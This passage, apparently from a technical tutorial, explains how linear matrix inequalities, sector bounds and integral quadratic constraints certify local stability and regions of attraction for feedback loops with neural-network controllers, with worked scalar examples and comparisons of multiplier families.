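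R_V has the block rows [I, 0] and [N_ux, N_uw], and R_φ has the block rows [N_vx, N_vw] and [0, I]. The decrease LMI is then

R_Vᵀ Q(P) R_V + R_φᵀ Ψᵀ M(λ) Ψ R_φ < 0

where Q(P) has the block rows [AᵀPA − P, AᵀPB] and [BᵀPA, BᵀPB], and "< 0" means negative definite. The first term is the change in V over one step. The second is the weighted sum of sector constraints for all the neurons.

For the containment LMI, suppose that the interval of the i-th first-layer neuron extends by a half-width δᵢ on either side of its equilibrium input, and let Wᵢ be the i-th row of W¹. The LMI requires the matrix with block rows [δᵢ², Wᵢ] and [Wᵢᵀ, P] to be positive semidefinite, which is equivalent to

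Wᵢ P⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ ≤ δᵢ²

The neuron's input deviates by WᵢΔx, and the largest value of this deviation on the ellipsoid ΔxᵀPΔx ≤ 1 is the square root of the left side. So the inequality keeps the input in its interval for every state in the ellipsoid. Only first-layer neurons need this LMI, because interval propagation has derived the deeper intervals from the first-layer ones.

The theorem states that if a positive definite P and a non-negative λ satisfy the decrease LMI and all the containment LMIs, then xₑ is locally asymptotically stable and the ellipsoid (x − xₑ)ᵀP(x − xₑ) ≤ 1 lies inside its region of attraction. For a plant with two states and a network with two layers of 32 neurons, the decrease LMI is 66 × 66, the 32 containment LMIs are each 3 × 3, and the solver solves for 67 unknowns.

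### The proof, step by step

Let x(k) be any state in the ellipsoid, so that V(x(k)) ≤ 1.

1. The containment LMIs place every first-layer input in its interval, and interval propagation does the same for the deeper neurons. All the sector inequalities therefore hold at step k, and their weighted sum S(k) is non-negative.
2. Multiply the decrease LMI from both sides by the vector (Δx(k), Δw(k)). Because the LMI is strict, there is a number ε > 0 with V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + S(k) ≤ −ε‖Δx(k)‖².
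3. Since S(k) ≥ 0, dropping it leaves V(x(k+1)) ≤ V(x(k)) − ε‖Δx(k)‖² ≤ 1. The next state is in the ellipsoid too.
4. Steps 1 to 3 now apply to x(k+1), and by induction to every later state.
5. Adding up the inequality of step 3 over all time gives ε Σ‖Δx(k)‖² ≤ V(x(0)) ≤ 1. An infinite sum of non-negative terms stays finite only if the terms go to zero, so the state converges to xₑ. And since V never increases, trajectories that start close to xₑ stay close.

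If the state is in the ellipsoid at step k, the sector bounds are valid at that step, and they imply that the state is still in the ellipsoid at step k+1. The argument is therefore an induction over time steps and is not circular. It needs both of these implications, so one P has to satisfy both LMIs.

### One neuron by hand

Take the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) again, now with the weaker controller u = −0.7 tanh(x). The equilibrium is zero, and there the linearized loop multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 at each step, so it is stable. With w = tanh(x), the change in V = Px² over one step is

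P(1.2x − 0.7w)² − Px² = P(0.44x² − 1.68xw + 0.49w²)

and the sector constraint with upper limit 1 and lower limit α contributes

2λ(w − αx)(x − w) = 2λ(−αx² + (1 + α)xw − w²)

The factor 2 comes from the matrix form of the constraint. As a matrix acting on (x, w), the sum has the rows

[0.44P − 2λα, −0.84P + λ(1 + α)]

[−0.84P + λ(1 + α), 0.49P − 2λ]

With the global sector, α is zero and the top left entry is 0.44P. A negative definite matrix can't have a positive number on its diagonal, so the test fails for every P and λ. The 0.44 is 1.2² − 1, which comes from the plant's growth without control. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version of this obstacle. It covers loops with a single layer of tanh-like functions, which have the same equations as a linear plant under a one-hidden-layer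 controller without biases. The paper's global-sector LMI has a solution only if the linearized loop and the loop with the nonlinear part removed are both stable and share a quadratic Lyapunov function. Here, removing the nonlinear part leaves x(k+1) = 1.2x(k), which is unstable.

Now restrict the neuron's input to within 2 of zero. The lower sector limit rises to α = tanh(2)/2 = 0.482. Since W¹ = 1, the containment LMI reads 1/P ≤ 4, so P must be at least 0.25. Taking P = 0.25 and λ = 0.2 gives the matrix with rows

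[−0.083, 0.086]

[0.086, −0.278]

The matrix has negative diagonal entries and a positive determinant, 0.0155, so it is negative definite. The ellipsoid 0.25x² ≤ 1 is the interval from −2 to 2, and the theorem certifies that this whole interval lies inside the region of attraction.

From x = 2, at the edge of the interval, the loop moves to 2.4 − 0.7 × 0.964 = 1.725, and V falls from 1 to 0.744. Applying the matrix to (2, 0.964) gives the same drop of 0.256, because the graph of tanh touches the lower sector line there and the sector term is zero.

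The decrease LMI limits how far the interval can grow. A pair (x, w) satisfies the sector constraint exactly when w = sx for some s between α and 1, and the next state is then (1.2 − 0.7s)x. This is smaller than x in magnitude only if s > 2/7, or about 0.286. Because the S-procedure is lossless for a single quadratic constraint, the LMI has a solution exactly when α > 2/7.

| Half-width of the interval | Lower sector limit α | Smallest P the containment LMI allows | Certified interval |
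| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.762 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 0.25 | −2 to 2 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 0.111 | −3 to 3 |
| 3.4 | 0.293 | 0.087 | −3.4 to 3.4 |
| 3.5 | 0.285 | 0.082 | none: the decrease LMI has no solution |

Setting λ equal to P works in each of the first four rows. The threshold tanh(δ)/δ = 2/7 is equivalent to 0.2δ = 0.7 tanh(δ), the condition for the controller to exactly cancel the plant's growth at x = δ, and its solution is δ = 3.49. A state that starts at 3.49 stays there, and one that starts further out diverges. So as the interval widens towards 3.49, the certified set approaches the whole region of attraction.

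This exactness occurs only with one state and one neuron. With more neurons, the weighted sum of constraints is weaker than the individual constraints, and with more states, an ellipsoid rarely has the same shape as the region of attraction.

### What the containment condition rules out

The decrease LMI still holds when P and λ are multiplied by the same positive constant. In the example, multiplying both by 0.04 gives P = 0.01 and λ = 0.008, whose ellipsoid is the interval from −10 to 10. But the loop diverges from x = 4, moving first to 4.10. The LMI proves that V decreases when the neuron's input is within 2 of zero, where the sector holds. The ellipsoid given by P is therefore certified only if it lies in that region.

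With several state variables, starting where the sector holds is also not enough, because the state can leave that region even as V decreases. Suppose the sector is valid for |x₁| ≤ 1 and V = x₁² + x₂². A step from (0.5, 3) to (2, 1) lowers V from 9.25 to 5, as the decrease condition requires, but the sector does not hold at the new state, so V may rise at the next step. The set V ≤ 1 avoids this problem because it lies inside the strip |x₁| ≤ 1, and any step that starts in the set and lowers V stays in the set.

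The consequences are worse when V is not quadratic. In *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) search for polynomial Lyapunov functions and describe a case where the decrease condition alone certifies an unstable loop, x(k+1) = 2x(k). The condition applies only for |x| ≤ 0.5, and V = (x² − 4)²/5 satisfies it. This V has a local maximum at x = 0, so it falls as the state moves away, from 3.20 at x = 0 to 3.10 at 0.25 and 2.81 at 0.5.

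Existing implementations of the polynomial method therefore solve a second problem to find the largest set V ≤ γ inside the region where the decrease condition applies, then check that V at the equilibrium is below γ. Here the search finds nothing, because every set V ≤ γ includes the points x = ±2, where V is zero. For quadratic V, a positive definite P rules out a peak at the equilibrium, so leaving out the containment LMI would make the certified region wrong, as with the interval from −10 to 10, but would not make an unstable equilibrium look stable.

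### Choosing the first-layer interval

The analyst has to fix the half-widths of the intervals before solving the SDP. The sector limits α depend on the half-widths, and the decrease LMI contains products of α and λ, so it would no longer be linear if the half-widths were also unknowns.

Yin and colleagues describe the choice of interval as a trade-off. A wider interval leaves room for a larger ellipsoid, but it also loosens the sectors, which makes the decrease LMI harder to satisfy. The decrease LMI determines which shapes of ellipsoid are admissible but not their scale, and the containment LMIs determine how large an ellipsoid of a given shape can be. Doubling all the half-widths would double every axis of the ellipsoid if its shape stayed admissible, but fewer shapes are admissible in the wider sectors. An interval narrower than the widest feasible one can therefore give the largest ellipsoid.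 In the scalar example there is only one shape, so widening the interval has no drawback until the test fails.

Since the effect of the width is hard to predict, Yin and colleagues suggest a grid search. They give every first-layer neuron the same half-width δ, solve the SDP for a series of values up to the largest feasible one, and keep the value that gives the largest ellipsoid. In their vehicle-steering example, the largest feasible half-width was 0.67 with sector constraints alone and 1.4 with the off-by-one IQC added. They compared the two methods at 0.6.

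La Bella and colleagues search in the opposite direction. They first solve an auxiliary SDP to find a sector in which the test is sure to succeed, then narrow the sector in fixed steps, solving again each time. They expect the best estimates near the widest usable intervals, but the algorithm still compares the estimates from all the steps and keeps the best one.

Using one half-width for all neurons makes the search one-dimensional, but it can make the certified set much smaller. For example, two separate copies of the scalar loop might have the controllers −0.7 tanh(x₁) and −0.4 tanh(x₂). The second controller is weaker, and its limit is 1.91 instead of 3.49. With a common half-width, the test fails beyond 1.91, so the certified set is at most a disc of that radius, with an area of about 11.5. With separate half-widths, the certified ellipse can approach semi-axes of 3.49 and 1.91 and an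 area of 21. A full grid over separate half-widths is infeasible for 32 first-layer neurons. A practical compromise, used in some designs, is to start from a box of states, which gives each neuron a half-width in proportion to its weights.

### Trace or volume

Several matrices P usually satisfy the LMIs for a given interval, and the objective decides which one the solver returns. An ellipsoid with semi-axes a₁, …, aₙ has

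trace P = 1/a₁² + … + 1/aₙ²

while its volume is proportional to the product a₁ ⋯ aₙ, or equivalently to 1/√det P. Minimizing the trace mainly lengthens the shortest axes. Maximizing the volume accepts a short axis if another is long enough.

| Semi-axes | Trace of P | Area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| 1 and 8 | 1.02 | 25.1 |

The first ellipse is better by the trace criterion, and the second is better by the volume criterion. Which one to use depends on the application. If disturbances can push the state in any direction, a certified region that extends only 1 unit in one direction is a poor choice, even if its area is large.

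The trace is linear in P, so it can serve as the objective of an SDP, but it depends on the units. Measuring a pendulum's angle in degrees instead of radians changes the weight of that axis in the sum, and so changes the ellipsoid the solver returns. The largest-volume ellipsoid stays the same, because a change of units multiplies all volumes by the same factor.

Maximizing the ellipsoid's volume means minimizing log det P, which is not convex in P. La Bella and colleagues avoid this by solving for S = P⁻¹. They first rewrite the loop in terms of x − tanh(x), whose lower sector limit is zero, and the decrease condition then becomes an LMI in S. Maximizing log det S is a convex problem and gives the largest volume. Maximizing γ subject to S − γI being positive semidefinite instead gives the ellipsoid that contains the largest ball.

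If the solver only handles P, a simple compromise is to minimize the trace at each half-width on the grid and then compare the resulting ellipsoids by volume.

### The procedure

1. Find the equilibrium xₑ and the activation inputs vₑ there. Linearize the loop around xₑ and compute its eigenvalues. If one exceeds 1 in magnitude, the equilibrium is unstable and no certificate exists.
2. Choose a half-width δ for the first-layer inputs.
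3. Propagate the intervals through the network and compute the sector limits α and β of every neuron around vₑ.
4. Assemble R_V and R_φ from the blocks of N, and minimize the trace of P subject to the decrease LMI, the containment LMIs, P > 0 and λ ≥ 0.
5. If the solver finds a solution, record P, λ and the volume of the ellipsoid. If not, record the half-width as infeasible.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 over a grid of half-widths and keep the best ellipsoid.

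The solvers used in step 4 accept only non-strict inequalities. For their examples, Yin and colleagues suggest either replacing "< 0" with "≤ −εI", where ε = 10⁻⁶, or solving the non-strict problem and then checking whether the solution lies on the boundary.

Because ε is fixed, the LMI's solution also depends on the units of the state. Suppose x in the scalar example is a position in metres. Rewriting the problem in millimetres, with the neuron's input still limited to 2 metres (2,000 millimetres), shrinks P from 0.25 to 0.25 × 10⁻⁶, a quarter of the margin ε = 10⁻⁶. The solver would then have to raise P until the certified range fell from 2 metres to about 0.5. Scaling the states so that typical values are near 1 avoids the problem.

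### When the solver finds no certificate

An infeasible LMI can mean that the loop is unstable, but more often the test is too coarse for the loop or the interval. The scalar loop is locally stable but fails the test both with the global sector, which is too loose, and on an interval of half-width 3.5, which includes states from which the loop diverges.

So the first response to a failure is to narrow the interval. For the loops they study, La Bella and colleagues prove that their local test has a solution for some sufficiently narrow sector if and only if the linearized loop is stable. If the test fails however narrow the sector, the linearized loop is not stable.

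The result requires sectors that converge to the tangent line as the interval shrinks. Sectors for tanh do this when the neuron rests at zero, but may not when a bias moves the resting point. An example is the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with the controller u = −3(tanh(x + 1.5) − tanh(1.5)). The neuron rests at 1.5, where the slope of tanh is 0.181, so the linearized loop multiplies the state by 1.2 − 3 × 0.181 = 0.66 and is stable. But if the analyst keeps the convenient upper limit β = 1, the sector always includes the line of slope 1, for which the factor is −1.8 and the loop is unstable, so the test fails on every interval, however narrow.

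Computing the upper limit from the interval as well fixes the problem in this case. On inputs between 0.5 and 2.5, the chords from the resting point have slopes between 0.081 and 0.443. The loop is stable for every slope between 0.067 and 0.733, so the test now certifies all x from −1 to 1. This fix does not work for a ReLU neuron that rests exactly at its kink, because its sector never narrows.

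Failures can also come from the solver. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* that these SDPs are prone to numerical issues and require a lot of computation for networks with many neurons. In exact arithmetic, widening an interval only loosens the sectors, so once the decrease LMI has failed, it can't become feasible again at a larger half-width. A failure at one half-width between two that succeed is therefore a sign of numerical issues.

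A failed LMI computation can sometimes be explained by the LMI's dual, a companion problem that has a solution exactly when the original has none. *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems* (Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues, 2025) examines the dual of a global stability test that assumes only that all the neurons share one function with slopes between 0 and 1. If the dual solution is a rank-one matrix and meets a sign condition, it gives a state h and a function within the slope bounds that makes h an equilibrium of the loop. In one example, with two states and four nonlinearities, h is (1.39, 1.03). A simulation with the same function from (−0.5, −0.5) converges to zero, so it would not have revealed this second equilibrium.

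If such a function exists, no choice of multipliers can give a global stability proof that assumes only those slope bounds and the shared function, because the loop is unstable for a function that satisfies both assumptions. But the function they find is piecewise linear and need not resemble tanh, so the actual loop may still be stable. Their result also assumes that the plant is stable without the nonlinear part, which excludes the loops in the examples above. The theorem is inconclusive when the dual solution has rank greater than one, or has rank one but fails the sign condition.

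Detailleur and colleagues recall that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard, even for a loop whose network has a single neuron. Any method that runs in reasonable time on all such loops will presumably fail to certify some stable ones.

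## Tightening the constraints when the test fails

The easiest changes to try after a failed test are a narrower interval, separate half-widths, and sector limits computed from the interval at both ends. If these don't help, or the ellipsoid is still too small, the next step is to change the multipliers. The sector test uses one number per neuron. Richer multipliers use more facts about the activations, for example that all neurons apply the same function, or that a neuron's function stays the same from one step to the next. In exact arithmetic, a richer family never does worse, because it contains the old multipliers as special cases. But it gives the solver more unknowns, and with the most powerful families the number of matrix inequalities grows exponentially.

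It helps to check whether the plant is stable without control before trying the refinements below. Several of them use only the fact that slopes lie between 0 and 1. On their own, they still allow the frozen network, where every slope is 0, so they fail for any plant that is unstable without control. For such a plant, the analyst needs positive local lower bounds on the slopes, or properties of ReLU that the frozen network violates.

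### Coupling neurons that share an activation

Two tanh neurons that both receive the input 1 must both output 0.762. The local sector [0.762, 1] lets one of them output 0.762 and the other 1. Applying the slope bound to the pair removes this possibility:

(w₁ − w₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (w₁ − w₂)) ≥ 0

When the inputs are equal, the left side is −(w₁ − w₂)², so the outputs must be equal. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) includes this inequality for every pair of ReLU neurons, each with its own non-negative multiplier. In the four-neuron example at x = 1, the sectors allow w₁ − w₂ to be as large as 0.538. The pair constraint lowers this bound only to 0.5, while the true value is 0.300.

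In matrix form, the constraint is wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0, where Q has non-positive entries off the diagonal and non-negative row and column sums. It reduces to the sector constraint when Q is diagonal. For the 64-neuron pendulum network, a full Q has 4,096 entries and a diagonal Q has 64, but the decrease LMI stays the same size because the constraint uses no past values of v or w.

Biases restrict this method because the certificate works with deviations from equilibrium, and two tanh neurons that rest at different inputs respond differently to the same deviation. If one rests at 0 and the other at 0.2, a deviation of 1 changes their outputs by 0.762 and 0.636. The pair constraint would then be false, and any certificate that relied on it would be invalid. *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* (Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues, 2021) therefore restricts coupling to networks without biases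 whose equilibrium is at the origin. By the same reasoning, coupling is valid within any group of neurons that rest at the same input, such as the first, second and fourth neurons of the example.

### Multiplying the ReLU inequalities in pairs

A stability test can use the exact ReLU constraints, w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0, once the analyst multiplies the inequalities in pairs. For every pair of neurons i and j,

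wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0, (wᵢ − vᵢ)(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0, wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0

and the last product is zero when i = j, so its multiplier can then have either sign. Richardson, Turner and Gunn (2023) used ReLU constraints of this kind to strengthen two classical stability tests. The circle criterion is the classical form of the sector test, and the Popov criterion adds to V a multiple of the area under each activation's graph. For ReLU this area is w²/2, so V remains quadratic in x and w but can have a different shape on each side of a kink.

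A small example shows what the products exclude. Take the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with the controller u = −0.7(w₁ − w₂), where w₁ = max(x, 0) and w₂ = max(−x, 0). The command is simply −0.7x, and the loop halves the state at every step. Yet the sector test fails on every interval, because both neurons rest at their kinks. Now add four of the ReLU constraints, each with weight 1:

w₁(x − w₁) + w₂(−x − w₂) + (w₁ − x)(w₂ + x) + w₁w₂ = −(x − w₁ + w₂)²

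For ReLU the left side is never negative, and the right side is never positive, so w₁ − w₂ must equal x. The frozen network at x = 1 has w₁ = w₂ = 0 and gives −1, which violates the constraint. Writing e = x − w₁ + w₂ and adding the constraint to the change in V = x² gives

−0.75x² + 0.7xe − 0.51e²

which is negative unless x and e are both zero. A small extra multiple of w₁(x − w₁) + w₂(−x − w₂) makes the form negative in the one remaining direction, w₁ = w₂ with x = 0. The result is a certificate for every starting state.

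ReLU is positively homogeneous, so multiplying its input by a number c ≥ 0 multiplies its output by c. If the plant is linear and the network has no biases, multiplying a whole trajectory by c therefore gives another trajectory of the same loop. *LMI hierarchies for stability analysis of ReLU feedback systems* (2024) proves that such a loop is globally asymptotically stable if and only if it is locally asymptotically stable. If it is stable, its region of attraction is the whole state space, and the containment LMIs are unnecessary. An actuator limit breaks the scaling because the command can no longer grow in proportion to the state.

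This also fails when the network has biases, but a local version still holds. If the intervals are short enough that every neuron whose input is nonzero at equilibrium stays on one side of its kink, those neurons are exactly linear, and the products remain valid for the neurons whose input is zero at equilibrium. The local version again requires the containment LMIs.

Homogeneity also lets an analyst rescale neurons before comparing them, as *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) does. Multiplying out the rescaled pair constraint for ReLU leaves only terms of the form wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ), which are already in the list of products. In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove the related result that the coupling matrix Q adds nothing once all the products are in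 use.

### Comparing different time steps

The off-by-one IQC excluded a tanh neuron whose input stayed at 1 while its output rose from 0.762 to 1, but let the reverse sequence pass. A second inequality closes this gap. Write p = w − 0.420v and q = v − w, using the slope bounds for inputs within 1 of zero. The off-by-one IQC sums pₜ(qₜ − qₜ₋₁), and its counterpart sums

qₜ(pₜ − pₜ₋₁)

with p = 0 before the start. When the output falls from 1 to 0.762, q goes from 0 to 0.238 and p from 0.580 to 0.342, so the sum is 0 + 0.238 × (−0.238) = −0.057. The counterpart excludes the fall and admits the rise, so the analyst needs both.

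Control theorists call a multiplier acausal if it pairs a signal with later values of another signal, as the counterpart pairs p at one step with q at the next. The proof can store p and form the product one step later, so it requires no prediction. Pauli and colleagues show that acausal Zames–Falb multipliers, which pair values in both directions over several steps, give a hard IQC, so a Lyapunov proof can use them. Biases cause no difficulty if each neuron is compared only with its own past and future.

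The main computational burden comes from storage, because the filter keeps the input and output of every neuron for each step of memory. For the pendulum network, one step adds 128 states, so P grows to 130 × 130 and has 8,515 unknowns, compared with 2,211 for the off-by-one IQC alone.

The same idea extends the ReLU products across time. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) did this for a single neuron, and Vahedi Noori and colleagues generalized it to many neurons in 2026. They tested both kinds of dynamic constraint on a recurrent loop with two neurons and a four-state linear part. The table gives their upper bounds on the L2 gain and average solve times. The numbers of unknowns follow from the sizes of P and the multipliers.

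| Steps of memory | Slope bounds: unknowns | Gain bound | Time | ReLU products: unknowns | Gain bound | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 | 14.22 | 0.39 s | 21 | 4.017 | 0.46 s |
| 1 | 49 | 1.787 | 0.40 s | 61 | 1.554 | 0.62 s |
| 2 | 99 | 1.698 | 0.57 s | 117 | 1.300 | 0.90 s |
| 3 | 165 | 1.698 | 0.76 s | 189 | 1.136 | 1.34 s |

The slope-bound columns already include coupling between the two neurons and comparisons in both directions of time. Without memory, the ReLU products cut the bound by more than two thirds. Slope bounds with one step of memory and no ReLU products give an even smaller bound, with almost no extra solve time. This loop is stable with the network removed; for an unstable plant, the slope-bound columns would be empty.

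### Full-block multipliers

When sector constraints are combined in a weighted sum, a positive term from one neuron can offset another neuron's violation. Suppose two neurons have the sector [0.5, 1], equal weights and inputs of 1. An output of 0.4 from the first is outside its sector and contributes −0.06. An output of 0.75 from the second contributes 0.0625, so the pair satisfies the summed constraint. Different weights can exclude this pair, but they admit other pairs that violate a sector.

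A full-block multiplier also weights products of signals from different neurons. It is a symmetric matrix Π for which

(v, Δv)ᵀ Π (v, Δv) ≥ 0

for every input vector v and every diagonal matrix Δ whose entries lie in the neurons' sectors. With these multipliers, the decrease LMI has a solution exactly when a single quadratic V decreases for every choice of slopes within the sectors. The loss from adding up the constraints disappears. What remains is the loss from the sectors themselves, since the slopes may still change arbitrarily from step to step.

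Pauli and colleagues reduce that loss by also bounding the slope between successive steps. A constant input must then produce a constant output, which rules out both the rise and the fall. The constraint still allows some hysteresis. An input that goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1 can produce the outputs 0.762, 0.964 and 0.893, because no inequality relates the first step to the third. A longer Zames–Falb filter does relate those steps, and Pauli and colleagues combine the two types of constraint.

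Their formulas give these counts for a network with two layers of 32 neurons, with one step of memory in each direction for the Zames–Falb multipliers:

| Multiplier | Unknowns in the multiplier |
| --- | --- |
| Sector, one weight per neuron | 64 |
| Zames–Falb, each neuron separately | 192 |
| Zames–Falb, coupled within each layer | 6,144 |
| Full-block, sector only | 8,256 |
| Zames–Falb, all neurons coupled | 12,288 |
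| Full-block, sector and slope | 32,896 |

The full-block rows require more computation than the number of unknowns suggests, because the inequality for Π must hold for infinitely many matrices Δ. If the diagonal entries of the block that multiplies the outputs are not positive, checking the corners of the box of slopes is enough, but 64 neurons have 2⁶⁴ corners. Using full blocks for small groups of neurons is a workable compromise. Sixteen groups of four neurons need 576 unknowns and 256 small matrix inequalities.

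### What "complete" means for ReLU

ReLU satisfies more quadratic inequalities than the products listed above, and Vahedi Noori and colleagues describe all of them. They split the inputs of n neurons into 2ⁿ sign patterns. Within one pattern, each neuron either outputs zero or passes its input through, so the outputs are linear in the absolute values of the inputs. A proposed constraint then becomes a quadratic form in n non-negative numbers, and it is valid exactly when that form is non-negative for every pattern. A matrix is copositive if its quadratic form is non-negative for all non-negative vectors, so the valid constraints are those whose matrices satisfy 2ⁿ copositivity conditions, one per pattern.

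"Complete" therefore means that the set contains every valid inequality that is purely quadratic in the inputs and outputs at one instant. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also prove that only two functions satisfy every inequality in the set, ReLU and its mirror image min(v, 0). No quadratic constraint can distinguish them, because changing the sign of every input and output leaves a quadratic form unchanged. This ambiguity does not weaken a stability test, because the loop with the mirrored activation has mirrored trajectories.

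The test may still fail to certify a stable ReLU loop. V still has to be quadratic, and the constraints don't connect different time steps and assume neurons that rest at zero. Checking whether a matrix is copositive is also computationally hard, so the solver uses a simpler sufficient condition, that the matrix is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and one with no negative entries. This condition is equivalent to copositivity only for up to four neurons.

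In their stability example, with four states and four neurons, a parameter α scales the effect of the network on the plant. The products alone certify the loop up to α = 0.699, and the complete set certifies it up to about 1.10. The semidefinite program has 87 unknowns with the products alone and 207 with the complete set. Computing 20 gain bounds took 17.5 seconds with the products and 22.1 seconds with the complete set.

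The incremental version of the complete set bounds how much a network amplifies a change in its input, and it needs 4ⁿ conditions. For a network with three neurons, it lowered the bound on the Lipschitz constant from 1.2528 to 1.1817 and raised the solve time from 0.3 to 3.6 seconds. The largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the bound is tight to four decimals.

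### What "non-conservative" could mean

A test is non-conservative for a class of loops if it certifies every loop in the class that has the property in question. For example, a full-block sector test is non-conservative for quadratic V when the slopes may vary freely, but it can reject a loop that is stable with its actual activations.

*Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails* (Kharitenko, 2026) shows that the Zames–Falb test is not exact, since a loop can be stable with every slope-restricted function and still fail it. The result builds partly on a small counterexample that ChatGPT 5.5 produced. The question had been open for a long time, and in 2020 *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators* still described these multipliers as the most general time-invariant class known for static monotone functions.

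The method resembles the one for ReLU. It sorts N successive inputs of one neuron together with zero. A nondecreasing function that maps zero to zero keeps the outputs in the same order, so the gaps between neighbours are non-negative for both inputs and outputs. Each of the (N+1)! possible orders gives one copositivity condition. The resulting multipliers can weight products of two inputs or two outputs, whereas Zames–Falb multipliers weight only products of an input and an output.

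In Kharitenko's example, a plant with two states and one scalar nonlinearity, Zames–Falb multipliers certify slopes up to about 1.84, regardless of filter length. The larger family reaches 2.1466 with N = 5, and the loop is known to be unstable for some nonlinearity with slopes up to 2.1471. The test with N = 5 has 720 copositivity conditions, which add about 40,000 unknowns if each has its own matrix of non-negative entries. N = 6 requires 5,040 conditions and does not raise the limit. To rule out rounding errors, Kharitenko also gives a certificate in exact fractions for slopes up to 2. Because the example has only one nonlinearity, it does not show how much the larger family would help with a neural network.

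A stricter standard is a test that is exact for ReLU itself. The programme of an April 2026 meeting lists a talk by Gramlich and Pauli (2026), *Non-conservative Stability Analysis of Linear Systems in Feedback with ReLU Neural Networks*. The entry's keywords include global asymptotic stability, quadratic constraints and LMIs, but it does not define "non-conservative" or name the class of loops. Even an exact test would probably be slow on some loops, because deciding stability is computationally hard in general. A global test also gives no region of attraction for a loop whose biases or actuator limits make it only locally stable.

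### When to stop

The most useful stopping rule is to compare the certificate with an opposite bound obtained from simulation, such as a simulated L2 gain or a diverging trajectory. Once the two bounds nearly meet, as they do in Kharitenko's example, further refinement can barely improve the certificate. If they are far apart, the certificate may be loose, or the simulations may have missed the worst case.

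Without such a bound, the analyst has to judge from the trend in the results whether to add more constraints. In the two-neuron loop with slope bounds, extending the memory from two steps to three increased the computing time by a third and left the gain bound at 1.698. With ReLU products, the same extension increased the time by half and lowered the bound by 13%. That improvement may be worth the extra time for an analysis that runs once, but not for one that runs after every training update.

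In most of the remaining cases, the choice of constraints depends on network size. The complete set took only a quarter longer with four neurons, but it has 1,024 conditions with ten neurons and more than a million with twenty. For a network like the pendulum controller, the first constraints to try are coupling or ReLU products, where the resting points allow them, then one step of memory for each neuron, and finally full blocks, but only in small groups. If these all fail, the quadratic V may be the obstacle. The alternatives are polynomial functions, as in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022), or neural networks trained as Lyapunov functions.

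## Certifying loops whose plant is uncertain or only partly modelled

Every certificate so far relies on knowing A and B exactly. But gravity pulls on a pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle, which no matrix can reproduce. A steering motor turns the wheels slightly more or less than commanded, and a spring's stiffness is known only to within a tolerance. A certificate can still hold if an inequality bounds the unknown part of the plant, because the S-procedure can then treat that part like a neuron. Unlike the sector of a tanh, which follows from its formula, a bound on actuator error comes from measurements and judgement, and if it is wrong, the certificate may be wrong too.

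### Separating the known part from the unknown

Yin and colleagues write the uncertain plant as a known linear system connected to an unknown block Δ:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B₁ q(k) + B₂ u(k)

p(k) = C x(k) + D₁ q(k) + D₂ u(k)

q = Δ(p)

The unknown part of the plant, Δ, takes the signal p as input and outputs q, which acts on the rest of the plant. The analyst expresses all assumptions about Δ as an inequality on p and q.

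Take the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7 tanh(x(k)) again, and suppose the actuator delivers anything between 90% and 110% of the command, with an error that can change at every step. Then p is the command −0.7w, with w = tanh(x), and the next state is 1.2x − 0.7w + q. The only fact about the error that enters the proof is

0.01p² − q² ≥ 0

This inequality gets a multiplier of its own. For neuron inputs within 3 of zero, the lower sector limit is 0.332, as before. Take P = λ = 1/9 and a multiplier of 5 for the new inequality. After multiplication by 9, the decrease condition requires that

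(1.2x − 0.7w + q)² − x² + 2(w − 0.332x)(x − w) + 45(0.0049w² − q²)

be negative for all x, w and q that are not all zero, and it is. The interval from −3 to 3 therefore lies inside the region of attraction whatever the actuator does within its 10%.

Similar numbers work for every half-width below 3.14, compared with 3.49 for the exact plant. No test could certify a wider interval, because an actuator stuck at 90% gives the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.63 tanh(x(k)), which has a second equilibrium at 3.14. From x = 3.3, the exact loop moves to 3.26 and converges, while the weakened loop moves to 3.33 and diverges.

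### Unknown parts with memory

Many actuator errors depend on past commands, and an IQC then describes them better than an inequality at each instant. The IQC comes with a linear filter, which has a state ψ:

ψ(k+1) = F ψ(k) + G₁ p(k) + G₂ q(k), ψ(0) = 0

r(k) = H ψ(k) + J₁ p(k) + J₂ q(k)

and it requires the sum of r(k)ᵀMr(k) from step 0 to any step N to be non-negative. The filter exists only in the proof. Substituting the equation for p joins it to the plant, and the extended state ζ = (x, ψ) then evolves linearly. Its transition matrix has the block rows [A, 0] and [G₁C, F].

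The robust theorem uses a Lyapunov function V(ζ) = ζᵀPζ of this extended state. With S(k) as the weighted sum of the neurons' sector constraints, its decrease LMI guarantees

V(ζ(k+1)) − V(ζ(k)) + S(k) + r(k)ᵀMr(k) ≤ −ε‖ζ(k)‖²

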